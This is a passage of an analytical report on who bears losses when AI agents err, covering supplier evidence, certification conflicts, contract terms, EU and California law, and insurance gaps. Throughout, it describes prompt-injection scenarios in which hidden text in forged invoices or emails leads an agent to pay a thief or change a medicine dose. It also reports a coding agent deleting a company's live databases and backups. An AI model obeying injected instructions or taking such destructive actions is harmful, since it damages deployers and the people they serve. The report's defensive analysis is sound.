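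This is a demanding and useful standard for large payments, but it would have helped less with the $4,800 invoice unless the deployer already had a rule about bank accounts. The payment met every other condition, so the system could have written a valid receipt for a payment to a thief. A CAGE-1 review might uncover the missing rule if its test scenarios included a changed account, but Sure's payment example uses bank details already on file.

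The scores in that example rise from 1 or 2 to 4 on most dimensions when the controls are added. They are illustrative and were not measured at a real company. Sure also says that CAGE-1 isn't a product certification, so a supplier can use it to organise evidence but can't hold a CAGE-1 certificate.

### When the results expire

A test result can go out of date when the model or the connector changes. A new model may follow an instruction that the old one ignored, and a new "create supplier" action may enable an attack that used to fail because the agent lacked the tool. Even a new standing instruction, such as "deal with urgent invoices promptly", could make a fraudster's email more persuasive.

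Attackers' methods change, so NIST, the US government's standards institute, says that security evaluations have to keep evolving. An agent that has not changed since it was tested a year ago may now be easier to attack.

| Change to the invoice agent | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version or major harness update | All the attacks, a sample of ordinary invoices, the logs and the off switch |
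| New standing instructions | All the attacks and a sample of ordinary invoices |
| Connector update that adds or changes an action | Attacks that could use the action, and what the credential allows |
| New mailbox, data source or type of memory | Attacks that arrive through it |
| Higher payment limit or wider access | The limits, and the calculation of the blast radius |
| Accounting system update | The limits |
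| Newly published attack on a similar agent | That attack |

Correcting a spelling mistake in an agent's instructions probably doesn't affect its security. But if the attack tests run automatically, it's easier to run them after every change than to argue about which changes need testing.

Testing on a fixed schedule is a poor substitute for testing after each change. If tests are three months apart, an unreported change will go untested for about six weeks on average, and for up to three months. The deployer should ask each supplier for notice of changes and, where possible, for the right to stay on a tested model version while it checks the new one. If a supplier won't agree, the deployer can run a small set of attacks every week and look for unexplained differences in the results.

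### A questionnaire for the invoice agent's suppliers

CoSAI's framework also lists the evidence that each supplier should provide. It divides this evidence into governance documents, technical records, operating records, assessments such as penetration tests, and attestations such as SOC 2 reports. Suppliers should provide more evidence for agents with more autonomy. The invoice agent pays small invoices by itself, which puts it at CoSAI's level L4, so its evidence should include regular reviews of its permissions, full logs of its actions, tests of how problems reach a person, and a test of the off switch every month or after each deployment.

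The minimum evidence that CoSAI suggests has some gaps. A model provider should supply the results of simulated attacks, and a cloud or platform provider a summary of a penetration test. But the minimum for a company that supplies the agent platform is a SOC 2 Type II report and documents describing how agents behave and how to override them, none of which necessarily involves an attack on an agent. CoSAI's four supplier types also have no obvious place for a company that supplies only a connector. The questions below use CoSAI's kinds of evidence and try to fill these gaps.

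| Supplier | Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| First company (model) | Which version will our agent use, and how will you warn us before it changes? | Model card and written notice terms |
| First company | How many distinct prompt injections did testers try on agents with tools, and how many worked? | Report on simulated attacks |
| Second company (platform) | What keeps other customers away from our agent's memory and credential? | SOC 2 Type II report and penetration test summary |
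| Second company | When did you last stop a running agent, and what happened to actions already under way? | Dated test result |
| Second company | What do you record at each step? | Complete log of one test payment |
| Third company (connector) | What can each tool do, and can we refuse an update that adds an action? | Technical specification and update terms |
| Third company | What other companies' software does the connector contain? | Software bill of materials (a list of components) |
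| Third company | Has an outsider attacked the connector, and what did they find? | Penetration test summary |
| All three | Which product, tools and versions does each of your certificates cover? | Full audit report and latest retest |
| All three | How soon will you tell us about a security incident? | Contract terms |

A dated test result is better evidence than a policy promising to run tests. A supplier that sends a SOC 2 report when the deployer asks how many attacks succeeded has not answered the question. The supplier may have good reasons to keep details of an unfixed weakness private, but it can usually share the number of findings, their severity and whether it has fixed them.

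The deployer also has to produce evidence about its own work. Ana Ruiz needs three things that none of her suppliers can provide: a record of the agent's permissions, the results of the payment-limit tests, and proof that an alert reaches someone.

### Certificates that the seller pays for

A questionnaire helps only buyers who can judge the answers. Many can't, which is the problem Ross Anderson illustrates with the used-car market. A certificate could solve this problem if bad products usually failed to get one.

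Suppose half of all agent platforms are secure and 95% of those obtain a certificate. If 20% of the insecure ones also obtain it, a certified platform has an 83% chance of being secure. If 80% of them do, the chance is only 54%, barely above the 50% for platforms overall. Buyers therefore need to know how many applicants fail. In AIUC-1, the supplier gets help closing its gaps before the attack tests and the final audit, so few may fail. Closing the gaps makes the agent safer, but if suppliers learn to fix only what the assessors look for, the certificate becomes less useful for distinguishing between products.

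The supplier also chooses and pays the auditor. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated and often gave ratings that were too generous. With AIUC-1, one company writes the standard, runs the technical tests, approves the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step.

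AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. This is a serious argument, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. Schellman says it works only as an independent assessor and doesn't advise the companies it audits. That removes one conflict of interest, but a supplier that finds Schellman too strict could still hire another auditor the next year.

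Outside supervision of the auditors would help more. ISO 42001 certifiers need accreditation, and the AICPA has issued guidance to help accountants spot risks when they review other firms' SOC 2 work. The partnership with the AICPA could bring some of this supervision to AIUC-1, but the joint offering is less than two months old. For now, buyers can reasonably use a seller-paid certificate to shorten a list of suppliers, but it doesn't replace testing the one they choose.

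Publicly funded tests could avoid the problem, because the seller wouldn't choose the tester. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on agent security in January 2026, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) followed in February. The initiative supports industry-led standards, encourages open protocols for agents, and funds research into agent identity and security. The research includes security evaluations that could help consumers compare products.

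*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reports that respondents to NIST widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that existing security practices still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Google asked in its submission for tests designed for agents, while Lockheed Martin and others wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities.

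These are sensible requests, but neither the February plan nor the May analysis gives buyers scores for comparing products, and NIST's planned guidelines are voluntary. The invoice agent's deployer could instead ask the second company for a contractual right to attack a test copy of its agent. Several of that company's customers could also share the cost of hiring one firm to test the platform. Each customer would still have to test its own connector and payment limits.

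## Who pays for the harm: contracts and law

When the invoice agent pays $4,800 to a thief, the money comes out of the deployer's account. The deployer will probably never find the thief, so it bears the loss unless it can make a supplier pay. To do that, it needs a promise in a contract or a legal rule that makes the supplier liable. A voluntary division of duties such as CoSAI's may help show which company neglected its part, but it doesn't oblige that company to pay anyone.

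### What suppliers' standard terms cover

The November version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes the customer responsible for what its agents do, what they share and what they buy on its behalf. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give them, and must provide oversight that suits the task, including setting limits and reviewing the agents' actions. If a payment goes wrong, the customer must promptly raise the problem with its bank or payment provider. The customer also bears the risk of using apps that connect ChatGPT to outside software.

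Other model providers have similar clauses. Under xAI's enterprise terms, the customer is responsible for every action in its accounts. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, Anthropic is not responsible for third-party features that a customer chooses to use. If the invoice agent's first company used terms like these, it would not accept responsibility for the payment or the third company's connector.

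None of these clauses distinguishes between a careless customer and a model that an attacker has tricked. The deployer could argue that a payment to a thief wasn't made "on its behalf", since nobody at the company wanted it. But relying on this argument would be risky, because the agent was using access that the deployer gave it.

OpenAI gives no warranties for beta features, which means it makes no promises about their quality or about the security of the customer's content. This matters for agents because companies often release new agent features as previews. A deployer should check whether each feature it relies on is a finished product or a beta.

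An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss. OpenAI's output indemnity covers claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. If an agent wrote a brochure that copied a photographer's work, and the photographer sued the deployer, OpenAI might have to cover the claim. The indemnity wouldn't cover the $4,800, because nobody is suing the deployer over intellectual property. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, an automated summary of the June 2025 terms, also describes an indemnity for intellectual property.

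Even the copyright protection may be weak for agents. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply if the customer combined the output with other companies' products or services, or ignored OpenAI's safety features. Agents usually combine a model with other companies' tools, so a customer should ask whether that alone cancels the indemnity.

Suppliers also limit how much they would pay if they were at fault. According to ConductAtlas's *OpenAI Business Terms*, a business can recover no more from OpenAI than it paid in the past twelve months. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause from the terms that excludes indirect and consequential damages for both sides. Its summaries are machine-generated, so a buyer should check the cap against its own contract.

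Companies that sell finished software have comparable terms. For example, Linear makes project-planning software with AI features, and its *Terms update summary June 2026* (2026) describes a new indemnity for intellectual property claims and liability caps that now protect both sides. The caps don't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. That exception would help a customer if Linear had knowingly left a serious security hole open, but the cap would still apply to an ordinary mistake.

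### What a twelve-month cap would pay

Suppose all three of the invoice agent's suppliers cap their liability at a year's fees, and an attacker steals $50,000, the most the accounting system lets the agent pay in a day. The fees below are illustrative, and the first company's fees are based on five cents of model use for each of 10,000 invoices.

| Supplier | Fees over twelve months | Most it would pay |
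|---|---|---|
| First company (model) | $500 | $500 |
| Second company (platform) | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Third company (connector) | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Total | $7,700 | $7,700 |

Even if all three accepted full blame, the deployer would recover about 15% of its loss. If only the model provider were at fault, the deployer would recover 1%. A liability cap based on fees protects deployers of agents especially poorly, because running a model costs very little compared with the money the agent can move.

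Negotiating a fixed minimum, such as "$100,000 or three times the annual fees, whichever is greater", would help far more than negotiating a higher multiple alone. Three times the first company's fees is still only $1,500.

The exclusion of indirect damages could reduce the claim further. The stolen money itself is probably a direct loss, but late-payment charges, staff overtime and a lost supplier discount might not be. Courts in different places classify these losses differently, so the contract should list which losses count as direct.

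### Clauses worth negotiating

Businesses rarely publish the contracts they negotiate, so there is little public evidence of what a private buyer can get. The US government, however, has its own versions of some vendors' terms. One is a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for federal buyers, who purchase through a reseller. Another is OpenAI's (2026), which the government's purchasing agency approved in April, and which still makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account. If a buyer that large accepted the clause, a medium-sized company will probably have to accept it too.

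It may do better with the second and third companies, for which the contract is a bigger share of business. Asking for specific promises about things a supplier controls also makes more sense than asking for a general promise to cover whatever the agent does.

| Standard position | What the deployer could ask for | Most relevant supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity for intellectual property claims only | Repayment of losses from a break-in at the supplier, or from a stolen credential it was storing | Second company |
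| Cap at twelve months' fees | A higher fixed sum for security failures | Second and third companies |
| Supplier may change the service | Notice before an update adds an action, and a right to refuse it | Third company |
| Customer answers for all account activity | An exception for activity caused by the supplier's breach of its security duties | All three |
| No duty to help with an investigation | Complete logs within a fixed time | Second company |

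The indemnity in the first request has to cover the deployer's own losses as well as claims by outsiders. Such clauses often cover only those claims, but in the $4,800 case the victim is the deployer itself.

OpenAI's service terms prevail if they conflict with the customer's main agreement. Their standard section on agents could therefore override a better clause that the customer negotiated in the main agreement, unless the contract states that the negotiated clause takes precedence. The deployer's lawyers should check every supplier's terms for a similar rule.

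### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving that the maker was careless. It expressly counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

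The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products from "after 9 December", while the old directive continued only for products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on the 9th. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in May, corrected this to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the old rules, though it may be hard to say when a platform that changes every week became a new product.

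Only individuals can claim, or others acting for them or taking over their rights. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. If an agent tidying a freelance designer's laptop deleted her family photos and her clients' files, she might have a claim under this directive for the photos, but not for the files.

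The invoice agent's deployer can't use the directive to recover the $4,800, because the deployer is a company and a payment to a thief isn't one of the listed kinds of damage.

The directive could still cost a deployer money, because a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Suppose a care home builds an agent to manage residents' medicines, and a hidden instruction in an email leads the agent to change a dose. An injured resident could claim against the care home. She might also be able to claim against the model provider, because the maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the whole product defective. Each liable company can be made to pay the full amount, and can then try to recover a share from the others.

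Several of the directive's rules bear directly on attacks:

- A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.
- A contract can't limit the victim's claim, so a twelve-month cap has no effect on it.
- A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can then try to rebut this.

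A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for prompt injection, which developers have known about for years. But a victim would first have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Every current model follows some injected instructions, and no court has settled how many make a product defective. The better argument might be that the agent as a whole was defective because it could change a dose without a check.

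The ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person, so caps may matter again after she has been compensated. If the care home pays her and then claims against its model provider, the provider may rely on the cap in their contract. A manufacturer can also agree in advance not to pursue a small software company for a defective component. If the third company is small, the second might have waived its right to recover anything from it.

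### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that develop AI systems, which it calls providers, and for those that use them. It lets authorities fine companies, but it doesn't create a general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022, then announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

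The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and make it suitably accurate and secure. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs the deployer controls for at least six months.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products. The list includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

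Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on that list, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk. It could become high-risk if the deployer reused it to screen job applicants. The deployer might then also take on the provider's duties, because the Act can treat a company that changes a system's purpose in this way as its provider.

Some duties already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) says that the July changes didn't suspend the rules for general-purpose models, and that transparency duties began to apply in August. An agent that emails a supplier's staff, for example, would generally have to be designed so that the staff know they are dealing with AI. Deployers must also take steps to support their own staff's understanding of AI, whereas an earlier, stricter duty required them to ensure it.

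A less noticed change affects companies that supply tools or components for high-risk systems. When the high-risk rules apply, these suppliers will have to agree in writing with each system's provider on what information and technical access they will give. The July regulation newly allows fines for breaching this duty. If an agent is high-risk, a company like the connector's supplier couldn't simply refuse to explain what its software does.

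The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, deals more directly with insecure software. Makers of products with digital elements must assess security risks, ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable weaknesses, and check third-party components. They must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027, but the duty to report actively exploited weaknesses and severe incidents began in September 2026.

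Whether the Act covers the invoice agent's software depends on where that software runs. A connector that the third company sells for installation on the deployer's servers would be covered. A harness that exists only as an online service generally wouldn't be, unless a product needs it to perform one of its functions.

The requirement for secure defaults would be relevant to a case like ServiceNow's, where agents could recruit one another unless the customer changed the settings. But ServiceNow sells an online service, so the Act might not apply to it.

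Regulators enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, like the AI Act, through fines and orders. The Cyber Resilience Act can also help an injured person indirectly, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The invoice agent's deployer does not get this help, so it should write the Cyber Resilience Act's security duties into its contracts so that a breach could support a claim for its own loss.

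### California's law and Singapore's advice

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the state's civil code, effective 1 January 2026. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is broad enough to include any of the agents discussed here.

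The law firm Baker Botts accurately calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the invoice agent leaked a supplier's confidential prices and the supplier sued in California, the deployer couldn't argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that the second company had ignored a known weakness.

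California's law applies equally to suppliers. If a customer sues a model provider, the provider can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own, but it can still blame the permissions the customer gave the model. The law therefore rules out the argument that nobody is responsible, and leaves courts to divide the loss among the companies involved.

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026, and Conventus Law (2026) classes it as non-binding. IMDA, the government agency responsible for the digital economy, published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

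IMDA also advises deployers to clarify each side's contractual obligations, especially on security, performance and data protection. If gaps remain, they should reconsider whether they can accept the risk of deploying the agent. They could look for another supplier, build the agent themselves or give it less access. This is sensible advice for a company that can't change a supplier's terms. Such a company can't make the first company pay more than $500, but it can lower the agent's daily limit from $50,000 to $20,000.

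| Instrument | Force in December 2026 | Does it help recover the $4,800? |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Binding through national laws, for products marketed from 9 December | No, because the victim is a company |
| AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | No, it works mainly through fines |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding, with most duties starting in December 2027 | Not directly |
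| California's AB 316 | Binding in California's courts since January | Only by removing one defence |
| Singapore's framework | Advice | No, but it helps in planning a contract |

For a business that loses its own money, the contract and ordinary negligence law therefore matter more than any of the new statutes. Negligence claims for purely financial loss are difficult in many countries, especially if a contract already covers the subject.

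### What courts and tribunals have decided

The best-known ruling on an automated assistant is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

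British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts, even in British Columbia. It also based its reasoning on negligence, so a company that could show careful testing might have a stronger defense. The chatbot only gave information, whereas the invoice agent makes payments. The case is mainly useful as an example of a tribunal firmly rejecting the "separate entity" argument.

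Two weeks later, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result. A business-information service's software had matched a record to the wrong company, and the service wrongly published that this company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The court held the service responsible because the service had chosen to let software do the work. Other German courts don't have to follow the decision.

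Both cases concerned the company that used the software, but *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, is about a supplier. Derek Mobley said that Workday's software had screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge allowed much of the case to continue, on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law because they had delegated part of their hiring to it.

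That ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, so the judge had to assume that Mobley's claims were true. It doesn't bind other courts, and it rests on discrimination statutes, which don't cover stolen payments. But it suggests that a supplier can't always leave liability to its customer when its software does the customer's job.

In an older and more authoritative case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault at a currency exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, which the court held was a breach of contract. To decide whether one side had known about the other's mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs could only do what he had written.

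Lower courts in Singapore must follow that decision, but it's hard to apply to an agent. If the invoice agent renewed the document-signing subscription, no programmer would have chosen to renew it. A court might still hold the deployer to the contract, because the seller had good reason to think the agent was authorised to buy.

### Should the party best placed to prevent the harm pay?

These rulings don't settle how a deployer and its suppliers should share a loss. A common answer in the economics of law is that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies a version of this to agents and proposes that responsibility should go to the party best positioned to prevent, monitor or control the risk.

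Their main subject is whether websites may refuse to let a user's agent operate the user's account. They analyse it with an economic model of three parties and acknowledge that the model doesn't produce a unique liability rule. They suggest the principle alongside the model, so it needs support from elsewhere.

Zhang and Xu also suggest how responsibility could be divided. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions beyond the agent's authority, unsafe automation under the provider's control, missing logs and misleading claims about compliance. The website would be responsible for careless login or interface security. The account holder would be responsible for knowingly choosing a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, misusing the agent or overriding warnings.

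This is far more lenient toward the customer than OpenAI's terms, which make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does. It is probably too lenient when the customer is a business. The invoice agent's deployer didn't knowingly do anything wrong, but it never set the accounting system to pay only into accounts on file, and that omission isn't on the list of account holders' duties. Zhang and Xu had shopping and social media accounts in mind, where the account holder can't change the website's security. The deployer runs its own accounting system, so it would have to be responsible for the website's part as well.

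The $4,800 payment shows why it can be hard to name a single best-placed party. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang et al., 2025) describes one way to assess negligence, which is to ask whether a party caused the harm and could reasonably have foreseen it. That test could count against all the companies, because each could have stopped the payment and knew that strangers send malicious emails.

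Comparing costs gives a clearer answer. Suppose 50,000 deployers use the same model, and attacks with changed bank details cost each of them $2,000 a year. A deployer can prevent all of its losses with a rule that costs $600 in staff time. The model provider can halve every deployer's losses by spending $5 million on training, or $100 per deployer.

| Precaution | Cost per deployer | Loss prevented per deployer | Net gain |
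|---|---|---|---|
| Rule about bank accounts | $600 | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| Better training | $100 | $1,000 | $900 |
| Both | $700 | $2,000 | $1,300 |

The rule gives the largest gain, and training adds nothing once the rule is in place. The deployer is therefore the best-placed party for this kind of loss.

But that assumes every deployer writes the rule. If only 30% do, the other 35,000 lose a total of $70 million a year. Training that costs $5 million would prevent $35 million of those losses, but the provider has no direct financial reason to pay for it if deployers bear every loss. If the provider bears every loss instead, deployers have no reason to spend $600 on the rule.

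A better approach is to hold each party responsible for the worthwhile precautions it could have taken. A deployer without the rule should bear most of the $4,800. The provider should bear part of it if the model was much easier to fool than the provider had claimed, or if the provider had skipped training that other providers consider routine. California's law allows for this kind of division because defendants can still present evidence of other parties' fault.

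Who pays depends on what caused the loss. Suppose the third company updates the connector so it can create new suppliers, but doesn't tell anyone. An attacker gets the agent to add a false supplier, then sends an invoice from it and a forged purchase order, which a clerk enters by mistake. The account is now on file, so the deployer's rule lets the payment through. The clerk made an error, but the third company could easily have prevented the theft by announcing the change.

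### The case for making suppliers pay

Some would go further and make suppliers strictly liable, so that they pay whether or not they were careless. The Product Liability Directive already does roughly this for individuals who suffer injury or damage to personal property.

Suppliers see attacks on thousands of customers and can fix a weakness once for all of them. They can also spread losses across customers through their prices, whereas one theft could ruin a small firm. Proving that a supplier was careless is expensive. An expert witness who spent 20 hours examining the model at $300 an hour would cost $6,000, more than the invoice agent lost. Under strict liability, the deployer would not have to prove carelessness. And if suppliers had to cover losses from successful attacks, they would have the financial incentive that Anderson thought good security depends on.

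Suppliers can answer that they don't choose what an agent may do. A provider that charged $500 a year couldn't afford to insure payments of $50,000 a day without raising its prices for everyone, including careful customers and those whose agents only sort emails. It might also forbid customers from using its model for payments. The second company could have a stronger objection if the deployer had ignored its warning about a changed bank account.

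Strict liability also requires a definition of failure. It's easy to tell when a car's brakes have failed, but harder to say whether a model has failed when it follows one injected instruction in 10,000, because it may be the best available. Making its provider pay for the resulting loss would encourage further improvement, though at some point a rule about bank accounts would prevent the loss more cheaply.

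Strict liability therefore seems most reasonable where a supplier has complete control and the standard is clear. If someone steals the agent's credential from the second company's servers, the deployer shouldn't have to prove how the thief got in.

### The case for making deployers pay

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) argues that responsibility lies mainly with those who use what others supply. He bases this on Promise Theory, his account of how independent parts of a system cooperate. Its central rule is that nobody can make a promise on another's behalf. A supplier can offer something, but the recipient decides whether to accept it. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle.

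An agent's model only returns text, so nothing it suggests has any effect until something later in the chain accepts it. Burgess concludes that the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent.

For the invoice agent, this reasoning leads to much the same answer as comparing costs. The last component that could have blocked the payment was the accounting system, which the deployer controls. The rule is also simple for outsiders, because a supplier whose prices leaked could claim against the deployer without working out which of four companies was at fault.

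But the party with the last chance to refuse doesn't always have a fair chance to do so. On a managed platform the second company runs the harness, and the deployer may be unable to see what it accepts, as with the update that silently added suppliers. Burgess allows for some of this by holding the provider responsible for serious bugs and accepting that negligence can shift the blame. With those exceptions, his position is close to blaming whichever party was best placed to prevent the harm.

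Identifying who had control also does not determine who should pay. A rule that always made the deployer pay would be easy to apply and would make deployers careful, but it would let a supplier save money by neglecting its own part in security, at least until customers noticed and left.

The deployer should therefore usually be liable to outsiders, as it was in *Moffatt*. It can then recover a share of the loss from a supplier that caused it. The table compares this approach with the probable outcome under standard terms.

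| What went wrong | Who should bear most of the loss | Who probably would under standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays into an account named in an email | Deployer | Deployer |
| Agent renews a subscription that nobody asked for | Deployer | Deployer |
| Connector update adds an action without notice | Third company | Deployer, apart from up to $1,200 |
| Thief steals the credential from the platform's servers | Second company | Deployer, apart from up to $6,000 |
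| Model is much easier to fool than its provider claimed | Shared by first company and deployer | Deployer, apart from up to $500 |

The last three rows are worth negotiating, because the standard terms there put the loss on a company that couldn't easily have prevented it. To use any clause it wins, the deployer will have to show which part failed. An injured person can ask a court for that evidence under the Product Liability Directive. Most of the deployer's evidence is on the second company's servers, so the deployer needs a contractual right to the logs before anything goes wrong.

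## Insuring against losses caused by agents

Standard contracts leave most of a loss with the deployer, which may then turn to its insurer. Insurance probably won't help with the $4,800, because business policies usually have a deductible (the amount the customer bears before the insurer pays), and the deductible is often more than $4,800. Insurance matters for losses that a company couldn't easily absorb.

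Many policies don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI", and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when ordinary business policies were covering hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies, and they have started to do the same with AI.

### Which existing policies might pay

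Chubb, a large insurer, warns that one AI incident may trigger several policies at once. The table shows how five common types of policy might apply to an agent's act.

| Policy | What it normally covers | A loss it might cover | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Break-ins, recovery costs and lost business | A thief uses the agent's stolen credential to wreck the supplier records | The agent wrecks them itself, with its normal access |
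| Crime | Theft from the company and fraud against it | The agent pays a forged invoice | The insurer says the company authorised the payment |
| Professional liability | Clients' claims over negligent work | An accounting firm's agent gets a client's taxes wrong | The firm's own losses |
| General liability | Outsiders' claims for injury, property damage or defamation | A warehouse agent sends a forklift into a visitor | Purely financial losses |
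| Directors' and officers' | Claims against a company's managers | Shareholders sue over poor oversight of agents | The original loss |

The most important insurance gap for agents is probably in cyber cover. Most cyber policies pay only after a security event, such as unauthorised access, but an agent can do damage without one (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026). In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live databases and backups of a company called PocketOS. The agent used a valid token with too many permissions, and no attacker was involved. Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that policy wording written with an intruder in mind may not cover such a loss.

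Crime cover has a similar problem. Suppose the invoice agent follows hidden text in forged invoices and pays a thief $50,000 a day for a week. The agent's credential was valid and the accounting system accepted every payment, so the insurer could argue that the company had authorised them. In a list of questions for insurance brokers, Chubb suggests checking whether an "authorised instruction" exclusion could block a fraud claim. The company could reply that the hidden text was a fraudulent instruction. Some cyber policies now expressly cover transfers caused by a deepfake (a faked voice or video), but a clause about tricking an employee may not apply when the thief tricks a program.

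If an agent mistakenly renewed an expensive subscription for five years, there would be no thief, and neither crime nor cyber cover would clearly apply. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may treat a costly decision as a "non-cyber event" if the agent was working as designed. A deployer should therefore describe these three cases to its insurer and get written answers before a loss occurs.

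### What the new exclusions remove

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard forms on which much of the American market relies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, and PropertyCasualty360 (2025) prints their full text:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
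- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising part.
- CG 35 08 removes injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. This definition covers the language model in any agent. The phrase "arising out of" could also cover harm that AI caused only indirectly. If a chatbot left a brake check off a forklift's maintenance schedule, a mechanic skipped the check as a result, and the forklift then hit a visitor, an insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI.

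These forms make little difference for the invoice agent, because general liability policies don't normally cover stolen money anyway. They matter much more for agents that publish text or control machinery.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that it also applies when a customer fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI. An accountant who relied on a client's AI-written spreadsheet could therefore lose cover without having used AI.

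### How widely insurers use them

Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted Verisk's AI exclusions. In 2025 a co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many had. *What construction companies should know*, from the large insurance broker Gallagher, says only that CG 40 47, one of the exclusions, is "beginning to appear" on policies.

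The best numbers come from filings, because American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, an association of insurance agents, covers more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April. About 15,000 were exclusions of all kinds, not only for AI. Seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%.

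Regulators had approved over 41% of the filings and refused fewer than 1%. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* puts the approval rate at over 80% for requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. The two figures cover different groups of filings, and many in the larger group were probably still waiting for a decision. Neither figure measures how often insurers use the forms. Big “I” calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which an insurer may attach to the policies of a few risky customers or to none.

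About 40% of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a company has used up its main policy. A company with $1 million of ordinary liability cover and $10 million above it could therefore have only $1 million of cover for AI, even though its main policy hasn't changed.

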